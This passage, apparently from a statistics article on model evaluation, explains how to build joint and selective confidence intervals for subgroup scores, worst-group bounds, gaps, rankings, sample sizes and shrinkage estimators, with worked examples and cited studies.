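Splitting wastes information, because the search never learns from the second half, even from items that end up outside the chosen subgroup. *Chiseling* recovers some of it. The method looks for a region of the data where the average exceeds a cutoff, and to find weak spots an evaluator could apply it to error rates. It starts with the whole population as the candidate region and then proceeds as follows:

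1. Reveal a small random part of the data and fit a model that predicts where errors are common.
2. Shrink the region by cutting away the part with the lowest predicted error rate, and reveal the items there.
3. Refit the model with the newly revealed items, and shrink the region again.
4. At chosen points, spend some of the error probability on testing whether the error rate inside the region exceeds the cutoff, and stop at the first success.

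Each cut depends only on items already outside the region, so the unrevealed items inside are still a random sample from it. *Chiseling* calls such a sample "untarnished". The tests also account for the earlier, larger regions that failed. For independent items with 0/1 scores, the chance of reporting a region whose mean score does not exceed the cutoff is at most α at any sample size.

The experiments compare the method with ordinary splitting and with a version of splitting that tests ten nested regions simultaneously. They measure success by how far the region's true average exceeds the cutoff, multiplied by the region's share of the population, and count a failed search as zero. With every method at its best split proportion, chiseling beat the next-best one by:

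| Setting | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Simulated yes/no outcomes, cutoff 0.9 | 40–150% |
| Simulated clinical trials | 20–59% |
| Simulated clinical trials, badly fitting prediction model | 13–40% |
| Survey experiment on support for welfare spending | 32–141% |

The yes/no simulations most resemble model evaluation, and they include the largest gain. But the main method tests one region against one cutoff, so an evaluator who wants intervals for five weak subgroups can't simply substitute it for splitting. *Chiseling* covers simultaneous intervals only in an appendix and lists tight intervals for the selected subgroup as an open problem.

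Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, also aim to avoid losing power by halving the sample. Instead of hiding half the observations, their method hides part of the information about every subgroup and reveals it as the analyst makes decisions. It limits the expected share of false findings among the selected subgroups, which is a weaker guarantee than joint coverage. The method applies to comparisons between matched treated and untreated people.

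### Correcting the winner by resampling

Another approach uses all the data for both the search and the estimate, then subtracts the exaggeration that the search caused. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) develops such a correction for clinical trials. The method starts from a fixed list of candidates, such as every combination of at most two patient characteristics. Each resample gives every patient a random weight, shifts all the candidates' estimates accordingly and selects a winner again. The winners' shifts are positive on average because selection favors candidates whose estimates shifted upward. The method subtracts this average as its estimate of the exaggeration. The same resamples give a standard error that accounts for the selection.

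They tested the correction on simulated data modelled on a German breast cancer trial. The treatment had no effect in one subgroup and helped everyone else, and they used three methods to search for patients whom it harmed. They measured the effect by the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of relapse with and without the treatment. Without a correction, the methods overstated the hazard ratio by 57 to 63% in the subgroups they found. With the correction, the average error was between −10% and +7%. For the method that searches a fixed list, the 95% intervals contained the found subgroup's true value 98% of the time.

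The correction does not remove the exaggeration entirely. León and Anderson prove that when several candidates are close competitors, the remaining bias can be on the order of the standard error. Rinaldo and colleagues had already shown that some problem of this kind is unavoidable without splitting, because no method can then reliably estimate the distribution of the winner's error for all possible true means, even with normal data and only a few candidates. Splitting avoids this by excluding the scores used to choose the winner from the estimate of its mean.

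The correction also applies only after a search has declared a subgroup, and it doesn't control how often that declaration is wrong. In the same simulations, where no subgroup was harmed, the three methods declared a harmed subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials. León and Anderson's later work adds a limit on false declarations for searches of a fixed list. The threshold comes from the distribution of the largest standardised estimate among all the candidates, as in the max-t method, so a longer list again means a higher threshold. All their evidence concerns treatment effects in trials, but the fixed list would matter just as much for a model evaluation. If a decision tree fitted to the scores proposes the candidates, it could propose different ones from another sample, and a correction that treats the candidates as fixed leaves out that variation.

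## Worst groups, gaps, rankings and sample sizes

Joint intervals also support claims about several subgroups at once. Suppose an evaluator has 95% joint intervals for all 20 languages in the 2,000-item evaluation. In any run where every interval contains its true mean, everything that follows logically from the intervals is true as well. So

P( every claim that follows from the intervals is true ) ≥ P( every interval contains its mean ) ≥ 1 − α.

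With probability at least 95%, all claims that follow from the intervals are true, however many there are and even if the evaluator thought of them after reading the scores. One such claim is that the number of languages with a true accuracy below 0.75 is at least the number of upper limits below 0.75 and at most the number of lower limits below 0.75. Another is that the average accuracy weighted by number of speakers lies between the averages of the lower and upper limits, calculated with the same weights.

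### Bounds on the worst-group score

The worst-group score is the lowest true mean in the family. Call the subgroup that has it w. The evaluator doesn't know which subgroup this is, and it need not be the one with the lowest observed score. If every interval contains its mean, then

min Lₖ ≤ L_w ≤ μ_w,

so the smallest lower limit is a lower bound on the worst-group score. Also, μ_w is no higher than any other subgroup's mean, and each mean is at most its own upper limit. So μ_w ≤ μₖ ≤ Uₖ for every k, which gives

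μ_w ≤ min Uₖ.

In a typical run of the 2,000-item evaluation, where every true accuracy is 0.80, the three languages that matter most might look like this:

| Language | Correct answers | Observed accuracy | Joint exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the small languages | 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.89 |
| Lowest of the large languages | 120 of 160 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| Highest of all | 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

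The worst-group score is therefore between 0.45 and 0.84. The lower bound comes from a small language with a wide interval, and the upper bound comes from a large language whose observed score wasn't the lowest. Since 0.84 is above 0.80, these data don't show that any language falls short of 0.80.

An evaluator who wants only the lower bound can skip the correction for multiple comparisons. The first inequality holds if the interval for subgroup w is right, and w is fixed before anyone collects data. So the smallest of 20 ordinary one-sided 95% limits is a valid 95% lower bound. In the example it is 0.56, compared with 0.47 for one-sided limits with a Bonferroni correction. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that every language has a true accuracy of at least 0.56, but can't make separate claims about the languages with higher limits.

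The upper bound has no such shortcut, because a single upper limit that is too low can make the bound too low. If all 20 languages have the same true accuracy and each one-sided limit misses 5% of the time, the smallest uncorrected upper limit is below the worst-group score in 64% of runs. Sample splitting avoids this by using the first half of the data to choose one language and the second half to compute its upper limit. That limit is also an upper bound on the worst-group score.

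### Gaps between two subgroups

Joint intervals for the means imply intervals for all the differences between them:

Lⱼ − Uₖ ≤ μⱼ − μₖ ≤ Uⱼ − Lₖ.

Intervals for differences derived from the simultaneous intervals for the means are valid but wide. With normal intervals, the margin for a difference is c × (SEⱼ + SEₖ), which allows both errors to be at their largest in opposite directions at once. The standard error of a difference between independent means is √(SEⱼ² + SEₖ²). Intervals built directly for the differences use this smaller figure, but they need a critical value larger than c, because 20 subgroups have 190 pairwise differences.

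Tukey derived the critical value for all pairwise differences between subgroups with independent errors and equal standard errors. The largest error in a difference is always between the subgroups with the highest and lowest errors, so a bound on the range of the 20 standardised errors also bounds the errors in all 190 differences. Under the normal approximation, that range stays below 5.01 in 95% of runs. A difference has √2 times the standard error of one mean, so the critical value is 5.01/√2 = 3.54, compared with 3.65 for Bonferroni with 190 differences.

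Unequal subgroups have unequal standard errors, but the same critical value remains safe for independent means. Anthony Hayter proved this in 1984 for the version known as the Tukey–Kramer method. These are the joint 95% margins at an accuracy of 0.80:

| Pair of languages | Implied by the 20 means | Bonferroni on 190 gaps | Tukey–Kramer | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 and 160 items | ±19.1 points | ±16.3 | ±15.8 | ±8.8 |
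| 160 and 40 items | ±28.7 points | ±25.8 | ±25.1 | ±13.9 |
| 40 and 40 items | ±38.2 points | ±32.6 | ±31.7 | ±17.5 |

Applying the max-t method to the differences instead of the means gives nearly the same result for independent subgroups and also handles correlated ones. Positive correlation narrows the intervals for the differences because shared errors cancel. For the ten translated versions of MGSM, whose means have a correlation of about 0.28, the standard error of a gap is 15% smaller than it would be for independent means. Gap intervals derived from the intervals for the means don't reflect this cancellation.

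The implied intervals have an advantage for small subgroups because the evaluator can derive them from exact binomial intervals. The direct methods in the table rely on the normal approximation, which is poor for a language with only four wrong answers. An evaluator who wants tight intervals for both the means and the gaps can divide the 5% error probability between the two families.

### The gap between the best and the worst

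In the typical run above, the highest- and lowest-scoring languages are 20 points apart, at 36 and 28 correct out of 40. An ordinary 95% interval for that difference runs from 3 to 37 points and excludes the true gap of zero. The Tukey–Kramer interval runs from −11 to 51. For 20 equally large subgroups with the same true mean, the ordinary interval for best minus worst excludes zero 92% of the time.

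The observed gap between the highest and lowest subgroup scores is larger than the true gap on average whenever noise can change which subgroup comes first or last. Let b and w be the subgroups with the highest and lowest true means. The difference x̄_b − x̄_w equals the true gap on average. The observed gap is never smaller than this difference, because no two subgroups are further apart than the highest and the lowest, and it is larger when noise puts a different subgroup first or last.

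Bootstrapping the gap biases it upward a second time. The observed means already contain sampling noise, and each resample adds more, which roughly doubles the noise variance. In the 2,000-item evaluation, where the true gap is zero, the observed gap averages about 19 points, so the resampled gaps average about 19 × √2, or 27 points. A percentile interval is therefore centred further from the true gap than the estimate is. Lum and colleagues' bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups failed for the same reason.

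With two groups, the gap between best and worst is the absolute difference. Ceross and Zhu (2026) studied this case in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, for audits of whether updating a model has changed the gap between two demographic groups. They score the updated model and the original, frozen one on the same fresh observations in each of ten reporting periods. The estimand is the updated model's absolute gap minus the frozen model's, averaged over the periods.

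In one simulation, the frozen model has a true-positive rate of 0.50 in both groups, while the updated model has 0.50 in one and 0.55 in the other, so updating widens the gap by five points. With 500 relevant observations per period in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, the estimated difference between the frozen model's two rates has a standard error of 2.5 points. The absolute value of that estimate averages 1.99 points, although the true gap is zero. The updated model's gap is two standard errors from zero, so taking the absolute value biases its estimate upward by only 0.04 points. The estimated widening therefore averages 3.05 points instead of 5.

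Averaging over ten periods makes this worse because it cuts the standard deviation to 32% of its single-period value without changing the bias. Ceross and Zhu's 95% percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true change in only 12% of 2,000 simulated audits. Still, 58% of these audits correctly concluded that the gap had grown by more than half a point, and none reached a wrong conclusion. This is possible because an interval can miss the true change and still lie on the correct side of the half-point threshold.

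A common remedy is the "basic" bootstrap interval, which reflects the percentile interval about the estimate and so moves it in the opposite direction. In this example, it raised coverage to 69% without changing the intervals' width. In another set of simulations, the same switch lowered coverage from 92.2% to 84.6%. It also raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 out of 2,000 audits, and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that the gap had shrunk by more than half a point. Neither kind of interval is reliably better, and an auditor with a single dataset can't tell which case applies.

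Ceross and Zhu also tried using a union bound to combine exact binomial intervals for the separate rates, much like the implied intervals above. In the three controlled examples they highlight, these intervals contained the true change in every audit but never supported a conclusion.

Joint intervals avoid the bias by covering every signed difference, in both directions, before anyone takes a maximum or an absolute value. If all of them contain their true values, the true gap between best and worst is at least the largest lower limit (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the largest upper limit. In the typical run, the Tukey–Kramer intervals give a gap between 0 and 51 points, and the exact intervals for the means give one between 0 and 54. With 40 items in the smallest languages, the data are consistent with equal true means and also with a gap of about 50 points.

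A gap can also shrink while results for a subgroup get worse. In a comparison on US census employment data, Ceross and Zhu found that updating narrowed the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, while the false-positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. With survey weights applied to the records, the gap instead widened by 0.53 points. An interval for a gap should therefore appear next to the intervals for the subgroups.

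### Confidence sets for ranks

A subgroup's rank is one plus the number of subgroups with a higher true mean. Joint intervals for the differences turn into ranges of possible ranks by counting. For subgroup j, count the subgroups that are certainly better, meaning that the interval for their lead over j lies entirely above zero, and call this number B. Count those that are certainly worse and call this number C. In a family of m subgroups, the rank of j is then between

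B + 1 and m − C.

If all the difference intervals contain their true values, every ordering the evaluator counted is correct, so all the ranges contain the true ranks at once. In the 2,000-item evaluation, no language is truly better than another, so at least about 95% of runs give every language a range from 1 to 20, even though some language always has the highest observed score and another the lowest.

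If the evaluator cares about only one language, chosen in advance, the family shrinks to that language's 19 differences from the others. Bonferroni's critical value falls from 3.65 to 3.01, and the range often gets narrower.

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) apply this to language models instead of subgroups. They use about 140,000 human votes between pairs of answers to rank ten models separately for ten kinds of prompt, such as code or creative writing. Each model has a latent quality score that depends on the prompt's tags, and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one model to the other. The researchers estimate the covariance of the scores with a bootstrap, find the critical value by the max-t method, and count the resolved pairs.

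The resulting ranges are wide. For prompts with a single tag, the average range contains nearly seven of the ten possible ranks, and only two of the 100 ranges contain just one. Those two rank Grok-4 first for prompts tagged "specificity" and Amazon Nova last for "creativity". Qwen-Max has the highest estimated score for mathematics, but its range is 1 to 7.

Each of the 100 published ranges covers one model with its own 95% guarantee, so five of them could be wrong without contradicting the stated level. Grok-4's first place was found by searching the whole table, so it needs the joint version, which Avelar Menendez and colleagues also derive but don't tabulate for these prompts. They also split conversations with several turns into separate comparisons and treat them as independent. If votes within a conversation tend to agree, the standard errors are too small and some ranges are too narrow.

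Clusters are also the main difficulty in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026), which compares systems that write reviews of biomedical literature. The paper declares one system better than another only if the gap between them exceeds a joint margin. In an earlier version with ten systems, 21 of the 45 pairs in one table met this condition. To check the margin on that version, the paper simulated a leaderboard on which no system is better than another. It centred the paired differences at zero and randomly flipped their signs for whole subfields of biomedicine, using the same flips for every pair. At least one false declaration occurred in 6.2% of 2,000 such draws, against a nominal 5%. Widening the margins by 2.7% would restore the 5% and remove one of the 21 declarations. The check uses only 23 subfields, but leaving out any one of them never reversed a declared ordering.

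Software can do the counting. Alongside its joint intervals for differences, Arawjo's evalstats package prints rank bands that mark statistical ties.

### How many items each subgroup needs

Solving the formula for the margin, h = c × √(μ(1 − μ)/n), for the number of items gives

n = c² μ(1 − μ) / h².

For an accuracy of 0.80 and a margin of ±5 points, μ(1 − μ)/h² is 0.16/0.0025, or 64. A pointwise interval needs 1.96² × 64, or 246 items. Covering 20 subgroups jointly with Bonferroni takes 3.02² × 64, or 585 items in each. The number of items grows with the square of the critical value:

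| What the joint 95% covers | Critical value | Items per subgroup | Items in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 subgroup | 1.96 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 subgroups | 2.58 | 425 | 2,125 |
| 20 subgroups | 3.02 | 585 | 11,700 |
| 100 subgroups | 3.48 | 776 | 77,600 |
| All 190 gaps between 20 subgroups | 3.54 | about 1,610 | about 32,100 |

Most of the increase in total sample size comes from having more subgroups to fill, and comparatively little comes from the joint guarantee. Going from 20 to 100 subgroups raises the number of items needed per subgroup by a third and the total more than sixfold. With 2,000 items, an evaluator can reach ±5 points for only four subgroups.

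The evaluator has to guess the accuracy in the formula, since planning comes before running the model. The safe choice is 0.5 because it gives the largest variance. With 20 subgroups, it raises the requirement from 585 to 915 questions per subgroup. Clustering also raises the requirement. In the earlier example with four questions per passage, each language needs 1.9 times as many questions, or about 1,110 instead of 585.

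If the total number of items is fixed, dividing it evenly best protects the worst-off group. Spreading the 2,000 items evenly would give each language 100 items and a joint margin of 12.1 points, instead of 9.6 for half the languages and 19.1 for the others. The lower bound on the worst-group score in a typical run would rise from 0.45 to about 0.57.

An evaluation with a margin of ±5 points detects a true shortfall of five points only about half the time. Suppose a company requires an accuracy of 0.85 and the true value is 0.80. The interval excludes 0.85 only when the estimate falls below 0.80, and the estimate is as likely to fall above 0.80 as below it. To exclude 0.85 in 80% of runs, the evaluator has to replace c in the formula with c + 0.84, where 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The required sample size rises from 246 to about 500 items for one subgroup,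 and from 585 to about 960 for each of 20 subgroups.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the effect of a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs of models on a real leaderboard. The correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.23 and the number of items needed by a factor of 2.11, which matches the formula for 80% power. No pair with a gap of two points or less had enough items even before the correction. The correction mainly affected the ten pairs with gaps of two to five points, raising the number without enough items from four to six. Gaps above five points were nearly unaffected, and only one of the 17 pairs between five and 15 points no longer had enough items.

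### What a report should state

Readers can interpret joint intervals only if the report states what the intervals cover. It should name the family, including any subgroups whose scores the evaluator computed but didn't publish, and state whether the evaluator fixed the family before seeing the scores. It should also give the method, joint confidence level, and number of items and clusters in each subgroup. For the 2,000-item evaluation, this note is enough: "Joint 95% intervals for accuracy on new questions in 20 languages, fixed in advance (ten with 160 independent items, ten with 40); exact binomial, Bonferroni-corrected."

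This information also helps readers who don't need the joint guarantee. Someone who cared about a single language from the start can compute its pointwise interval from the number of items and correct answers. With normal intervals, they can more simply multiply the joint margin by 1.96/3.02, which reduces a margin of 19.1 points to 12.4 points.

Official guidance on evaluations is recent and mostly covers more basic matters than simultaneous intervals. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a public draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), that part addresses quantifying uncertainty, sharing data and qualifying claims, and suggests reporting results for individual items as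 well as averages. Item-level results let readers compute joint intervals for any family of estimates they choose.

In their comment on the draft, the Princeton researchers ask for worst-case outcomes alongside averages. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups ask for results for high-stakes systems to be broken down by protected class, including race, religion, sex and disability. Either change would add numbers to each report and give readers more chances to pick out an extreme result, but neither comment covers how to adjust intervals for the number of comparisons.

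In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*. It recommends reporting standard errors or intervals and, where possible, using a power analysis to choose the number of items. It doesn't mention multiple comparisons, although it suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessments, which raise the problem of selecting the lowest score. It leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice, and a preregistered plan is a natural place to define the family of comparisons.

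One of its recommendations widens joint intervals by leaving fewer items for the final scores. As a starting point, it advises evaluators to use 70 to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings and 20 to 30% for the final scores, although it says large item sets need a smaller tuning share. Using separate items keeps the tuning from biasing the final scores. But if an evaluator applied those percentages to 2,000 items spread evenly over 20 languages, each language would have only 20 to 30 items for its final score, and the joint margins at an accuracy of 0.80 would be 22 to 27 percentage points.

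## Narrower intervals with weaker guarantees

Joint intervals for small subgroups, with margins of 20 points or more, often give an evaluator very little information. Statisticians have proposed four alternatives: leaving the intervals unadjusted, pooling information across subgroups, limiting the share of reported intervals that miss their true means, and only flagging the subgroups that seem to fall short. Each gives up the guarantee that every interval contains its true mean and offers a different guarantee instead.

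### Leaving the intervals unadjusted

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against adjustment in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that adjusting for many comparisons reduces false alarms only by missing more real effects. He also objected to the premise behind routine adjustment, that chance is the first explanation for anything found in the data. He called this premise the "universal null hypothesis" and thought it undermined science, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. He believed scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls Rothman's argument the clearest objection to adjustment.

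An example shows the size of the drawback he describes. Suppose a company requires an accuracy of 0.80, and one language with 160 items has a true accuracy of 0.70. Under the normal approximation, its pointwise 95% interval lies entirely below 0.80 in 79% of runs. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 languages, this falls to 40%. However, if the other 19 languages have true accuracies of exactly 0.80, at least one of their pointwise intervals misses the true value by lying entirely below 0.80 in 38% of runs, compared with 2% for the Bonferroni intervals.

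Rothman's point about the universal null hypothesis applies less to intervals than to tests, because an interval misses the true mean when the estimate is too far from it, whatever that mean is. Twenty independent 95% pointwise intervals have a joint coverage of 36% even if all 20 languages have different true accuracies.

Andrew Frane, who defends adjustment, makes a similar reply about tests. Bonferroni's correction supports a separate statement about each hypothesis, and it limits the chance of any false alarm even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. One critic had compared the correction to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. As Frane points out, that comparison describes a single overall test.

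Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, also reject the usual corrections, but they replace separate estimates with a multilevel model, which estimates all the groups together and pulls their estimates towards each other. They doubt that true effects are ever exactly zero in social science, and are more concerned about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size.

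They compared this with separate, unadjusted estimates in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. Each school's estimated effect had a standard error between 9 and 18 points. In each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they tested all 28 differences between schools:

| Standard deviation of the true effects | Analysis | Significant differences | Of these, right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
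| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller effects, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of datasets, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the separate estimates "clearly" need some correction in this case. This is good evidence for adjusting intervals when noise is large and true differences are small, as is usual with 40-item subgroups.

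They also accept that a classical correction may be reasonable when true differences are close to zero. Their example is a study reporting that attractive parents have more daughters. Its p-value was 0.015, but they counted 20 comparisons its author could have made, and the Bonferroni threshold for 20 comparisons is 0.0025.

### Pooling information across subgroups

A multilevel model treats the true subgroup means as draws from a common distribution. Call the mean of that distribution M and its variance τ². The model then replaces each observed score with

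shrunk estimate = M + wₖ (x̄ₖ − M), where wₖ = τ² / (τ² + SEₖ²).

The weight wₖ is close to 1 when the subgroup has many items and close to 0 when its score is mostly noise. Statisticians call this weighting shrinkage. The evaluator estimates M and τ² from the scores. One way to estimate τ² is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance between subgroup scores.

For example, an evaluation might cover 20 languages with 40 items each, with a true accuracy of 0.60 in Swahili and 0.80 in the other 19. For simplicity, this example assumes that the evaluator shrinks scores towards 0.80 and knows τ², the average squared deviation of the true means from 0.80. Only Swahili deviates, so τ² = 0.20²/20 = 0.002. At an accuracy of 0.80, the squared standard error is 0.004, so the weight on the observed score is 0.002/(0.002 + 0.004), or one third. An observed score of 0.70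 becomes 0.77. With 160 items per language, the weight would be two thirds and the same score would become 0.73.

If the true means follow a normal distribution, the matching 95% interval is

shrunk estimate ± 1.96 × √wₖ × SEₖ.

For a 40-item language, this margin is 7.2 points. The pointwise margin is 12.4 points and the joint one 19.1.

Pooling also makes it harder for a difference between two subgroups to be significant. Gelman and colleagues show that, for subgroups of equal size, pooling divides the standardised difference by √(1 + SE²/τ²). In the Swahili example that is √3, so an observed gap has to reach 3.39 standard errors instead of 1.96. The Tukey–Kramer critical value for 20 subgroups is nearly the same, at 3.54. But if τ² were ten times the squared standard error, the threshold would be only 2.06. The multilevel correction therefore depends on how much the subgroups really vary,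 unlike Bonferroni's, which depends only on their number. When Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across US states, where the true differences are large, more pairs of states differed significantly under their model than under a classical correction.

The model assumes that the subgroups are exchangeable, meaning that nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one to score higher than another. This is doubtful for languages, because language models usually do worse in languages with little training text. An evaluator can add the amount of training text as a predictor and shrink each score towards the fitted line. Gelman and colleagues admit that complicated families are harder. For example, they would not treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and racial group as exchangeable, and they say such cases need more research.

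### Structured regression and SureMap

Two papers from 2024 adapted pooling to the evaluation of AI models. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, predict each subgroup's score from its attributes. The predictors include race, age, sex and every combination of the three, along with explanatory features such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. They choose the intercept and the coefficients θⱼ to minimise

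Σₖ (predicted scoreₖ − x̄ₖ)² / SEₖ² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The first sum measures how well the predictions fit the observed scores, with less weight on noisy scores. The second penalises large coefficients. If λ is zero, the predictions equal the observed scores, and if λ is very large, every subgroup gets the same prediction. Cross-validation picks a value in between.

Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and drew evaluation samples of 5,000, which contained 32 subgroups. Nearly half of the subgroups had fewer than 25 patients. Across 20 samples and six performance measures, structured regression was much more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately, especially for the small subgroups. Two simpler shrinkage methods did about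 as well, but the researchers knew of no standard way to build confidence intervals for them.

The intervals for structured regression come from a special bootstrap, because ordinary intervals around a deliberately biased estimate are too narrow. They were up to 20% narrower than pointwise intervals, and their coverage, averaged over all 32 subgroups, was close to the stated level. Coverage could still be below that level for some subgroups.

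Pooling doesn't remove the need to allow for clusters, such as multiple recordings from the same speaker. Their second test used 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers to compare five commercial speech recognition systems. When they treated every recording as independent, they found evidence of an extra effect for particular combinations of race and sex. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings first, though race and sex still had separate effects.

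*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) builds the structure of the subgroups into the distribution of the true means. With two attributes, such as sex and age, a subgroup's mean is the sum of an overall effect, a sex effect, an age effect and an effect specific to that subgroup. Each kind of effect has its own variance. The estimate for women over 64 can then also use scores from all women and from everyone over 64. SureMap chooses the variances using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the average squared error from the observed scores without setting any data aside.

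SureMap beat every method it was compared with, including structured regression, on the diabetes data and on a task in which Llama 3 70B predicted incomes from census records. On a speech recognition task, it roughly tied with an older shrinkage method. Most of its advantage came from the overall and single-attribute effects. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the results slightly worse in one experiment.

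The method can also combine evaluations by several customers of the same model, who need to share only their subgroup averages and counts. Khodak and colleagues simulated this with 50 US states and territories as the customers, each evaluating an income predictor trained on data from California. Sharing roughly halved the typical state's error compared with separate estimates, and data from even one other customer helped, but sharing made the estimates worse in two states.

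Both papers score methods by their error averaged over subgroups. Khodak and colleagues also left out subgroups with fewer than 40 observations in the full data, because they had no reliable true value for them. The results are therefore little evidence of how badly shrinkage can go wrong for one rare, unusual subgroup. The SureMap paper warns that shrinkage biases estimates "towards *less disparity*" and could make a model look fairer than it is. It calls for confidence intervals alongside the estimates, but its experiments don't test any.

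### What average coverage allows

Swahili shows how serious this can be. Its shrunk estimate is 0.73 on average, 13 points above its true accuracy of 0.60. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors in the example:

| | Separate estimates | Shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 languages together | 6.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Swahili alone | 7.7 points | 13.6 points |

The shrunk intervals, with a margin of 7.2 points, contain the true accuracy in less than 1% of runs for Swahili and in more than 99% of runs for each of the other 19 languages. The average over all 20 languages is 95%.

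Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, define average coverage as

(1/m) × Σₖ P( interval k contains μₖ ) ≥ 1 − α.

"Empirical Bayes" means that the evaluator estimates the distribution of the true means from the data. Ordinary empirical Bayes intervals assume that this distribution is normal. In the Swahili example, the average coverage is correct even though the assumption is false, but Armstrong and colleagues show that average coverage can fall as low as 74% for other distributions.

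Their robust intervals keep the shrunk estimate but use a larger critical value. To choose it, they find which distribution of true means with the estimated variance would make the intervals miss most often, then widen the intervals until average coverage is 95% even in that case. In the Swahili example, this raises the margin from 7.2 to 10.2 points, which is narrower than the pointwise 12.4, but the interval still contains Swahili's true accuracy in only about one run in eight. They recommend also using the distribution's fourth moment, which usually narrows the intervals.

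Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that anyone who uses shrunk estimates has already chosen good performance for the group over protection for each member, so the intervals may as well reflect the same choice. They also point out that if each interval must cover its own mean with probability 95%, no method can make its expected length more than 15% shorter than the usual interval's. Intervals with average coverage can be much shorter. In their study of how US neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were on average 12 to 25% as long as the unshrunk ones.

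A defender of joint coverage would answer that evaluators usually report subgroups to find the unusual one. With 95% average coverage over 20 languages, the interval for one language can miss its true mean every time, and with shrinkage that language is likely to be the one furthest from the rest.

### The false coverage rate

An evaluator who computes 20 scores may want to report intervals for only the five lowest. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, showed that ordinary intervals lose their stated coverage after such a selection. They proposed controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss. If R is the number of reported intervals and V the number of those that miss, it is

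E[ V / max(R, 1) ].

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the evaluator reports nothing.

Their adjustment gives each reported interval the level 1 − αR/m, where m is the number of subgroups considered. For five subgroups selected from 20, the level is

1 − 0.05 × 5/20 = 0.9875,

and the critical value is 2.50. The margin for a 40-item language is then 15.8 points, between the pointwise 12.4 and the joint 19.1.

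The proof is short when the evaluator always selects five languages. Intervals at this level for all 20 languages would produce 20 × 0.0125 = 0.25 misses on average. The five reported intervals can't include more misses than all 20 do, so on average at most 0.25 of them miss, which is 5% of five. This argument holds for any dependence between subgroups. If the number selected depends on the scores, as when the evaluator reports every language below 0.75, the proof requires further conditions. For a simple rule like this, independent estimates are enough.

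Joint coverage implies control of the false coverage rate, because the share of intervals that miss is zero unless at least one misses, and it never exceeds 1. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes that the reverse doesn't hold. *Selective Sign-Determining Multiple Confidence Intervals with FCR Control* (2014) points out that intervals at Bonferroni's level, 1 − α/m, trivially control the false coverage rate.

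Intervals can meet the weaker guarantee and still miss often for the most interesting subgroup. Suppose the scores for all 20 languages are independent, with the same true accuracy and the same number of items, and the evaluator reports the five lowest. By the normal approximation, the adjusted intervals have a false coverage rate of 2.5%, well within the limit, but the interval for the lowest score misses the true accuracy in 12% of runs. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) criticizes such intervals in general because their coverage is too low for the top-ranked estimates and too high for less interesting ones ranked lower.

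*Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* explains why no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every subgroup given that the evaluator selects it. Suppose every true accuracy is 0.80 and the evaluator reports only languages whose intervals exclude 0.80. Then every reported interval excludes the true accuracy, however wide the method's intervals usually are.

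The adjustment also creates an incentive to report more subgroups, because doing so makes every interval narrower. An evaluator who reports all 20 can use ordinary 95% intervals. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) observes that false coverage control then guarantees only average coverage. Publishing the other 15 languages would therefore cut Swahili's margin from 15.8 points to 12.4 without adding any evidence about Swahili. A reader who then picks out the lowest score is making a new selection, and joint intervals account for that selection but false coverage control doesn't.

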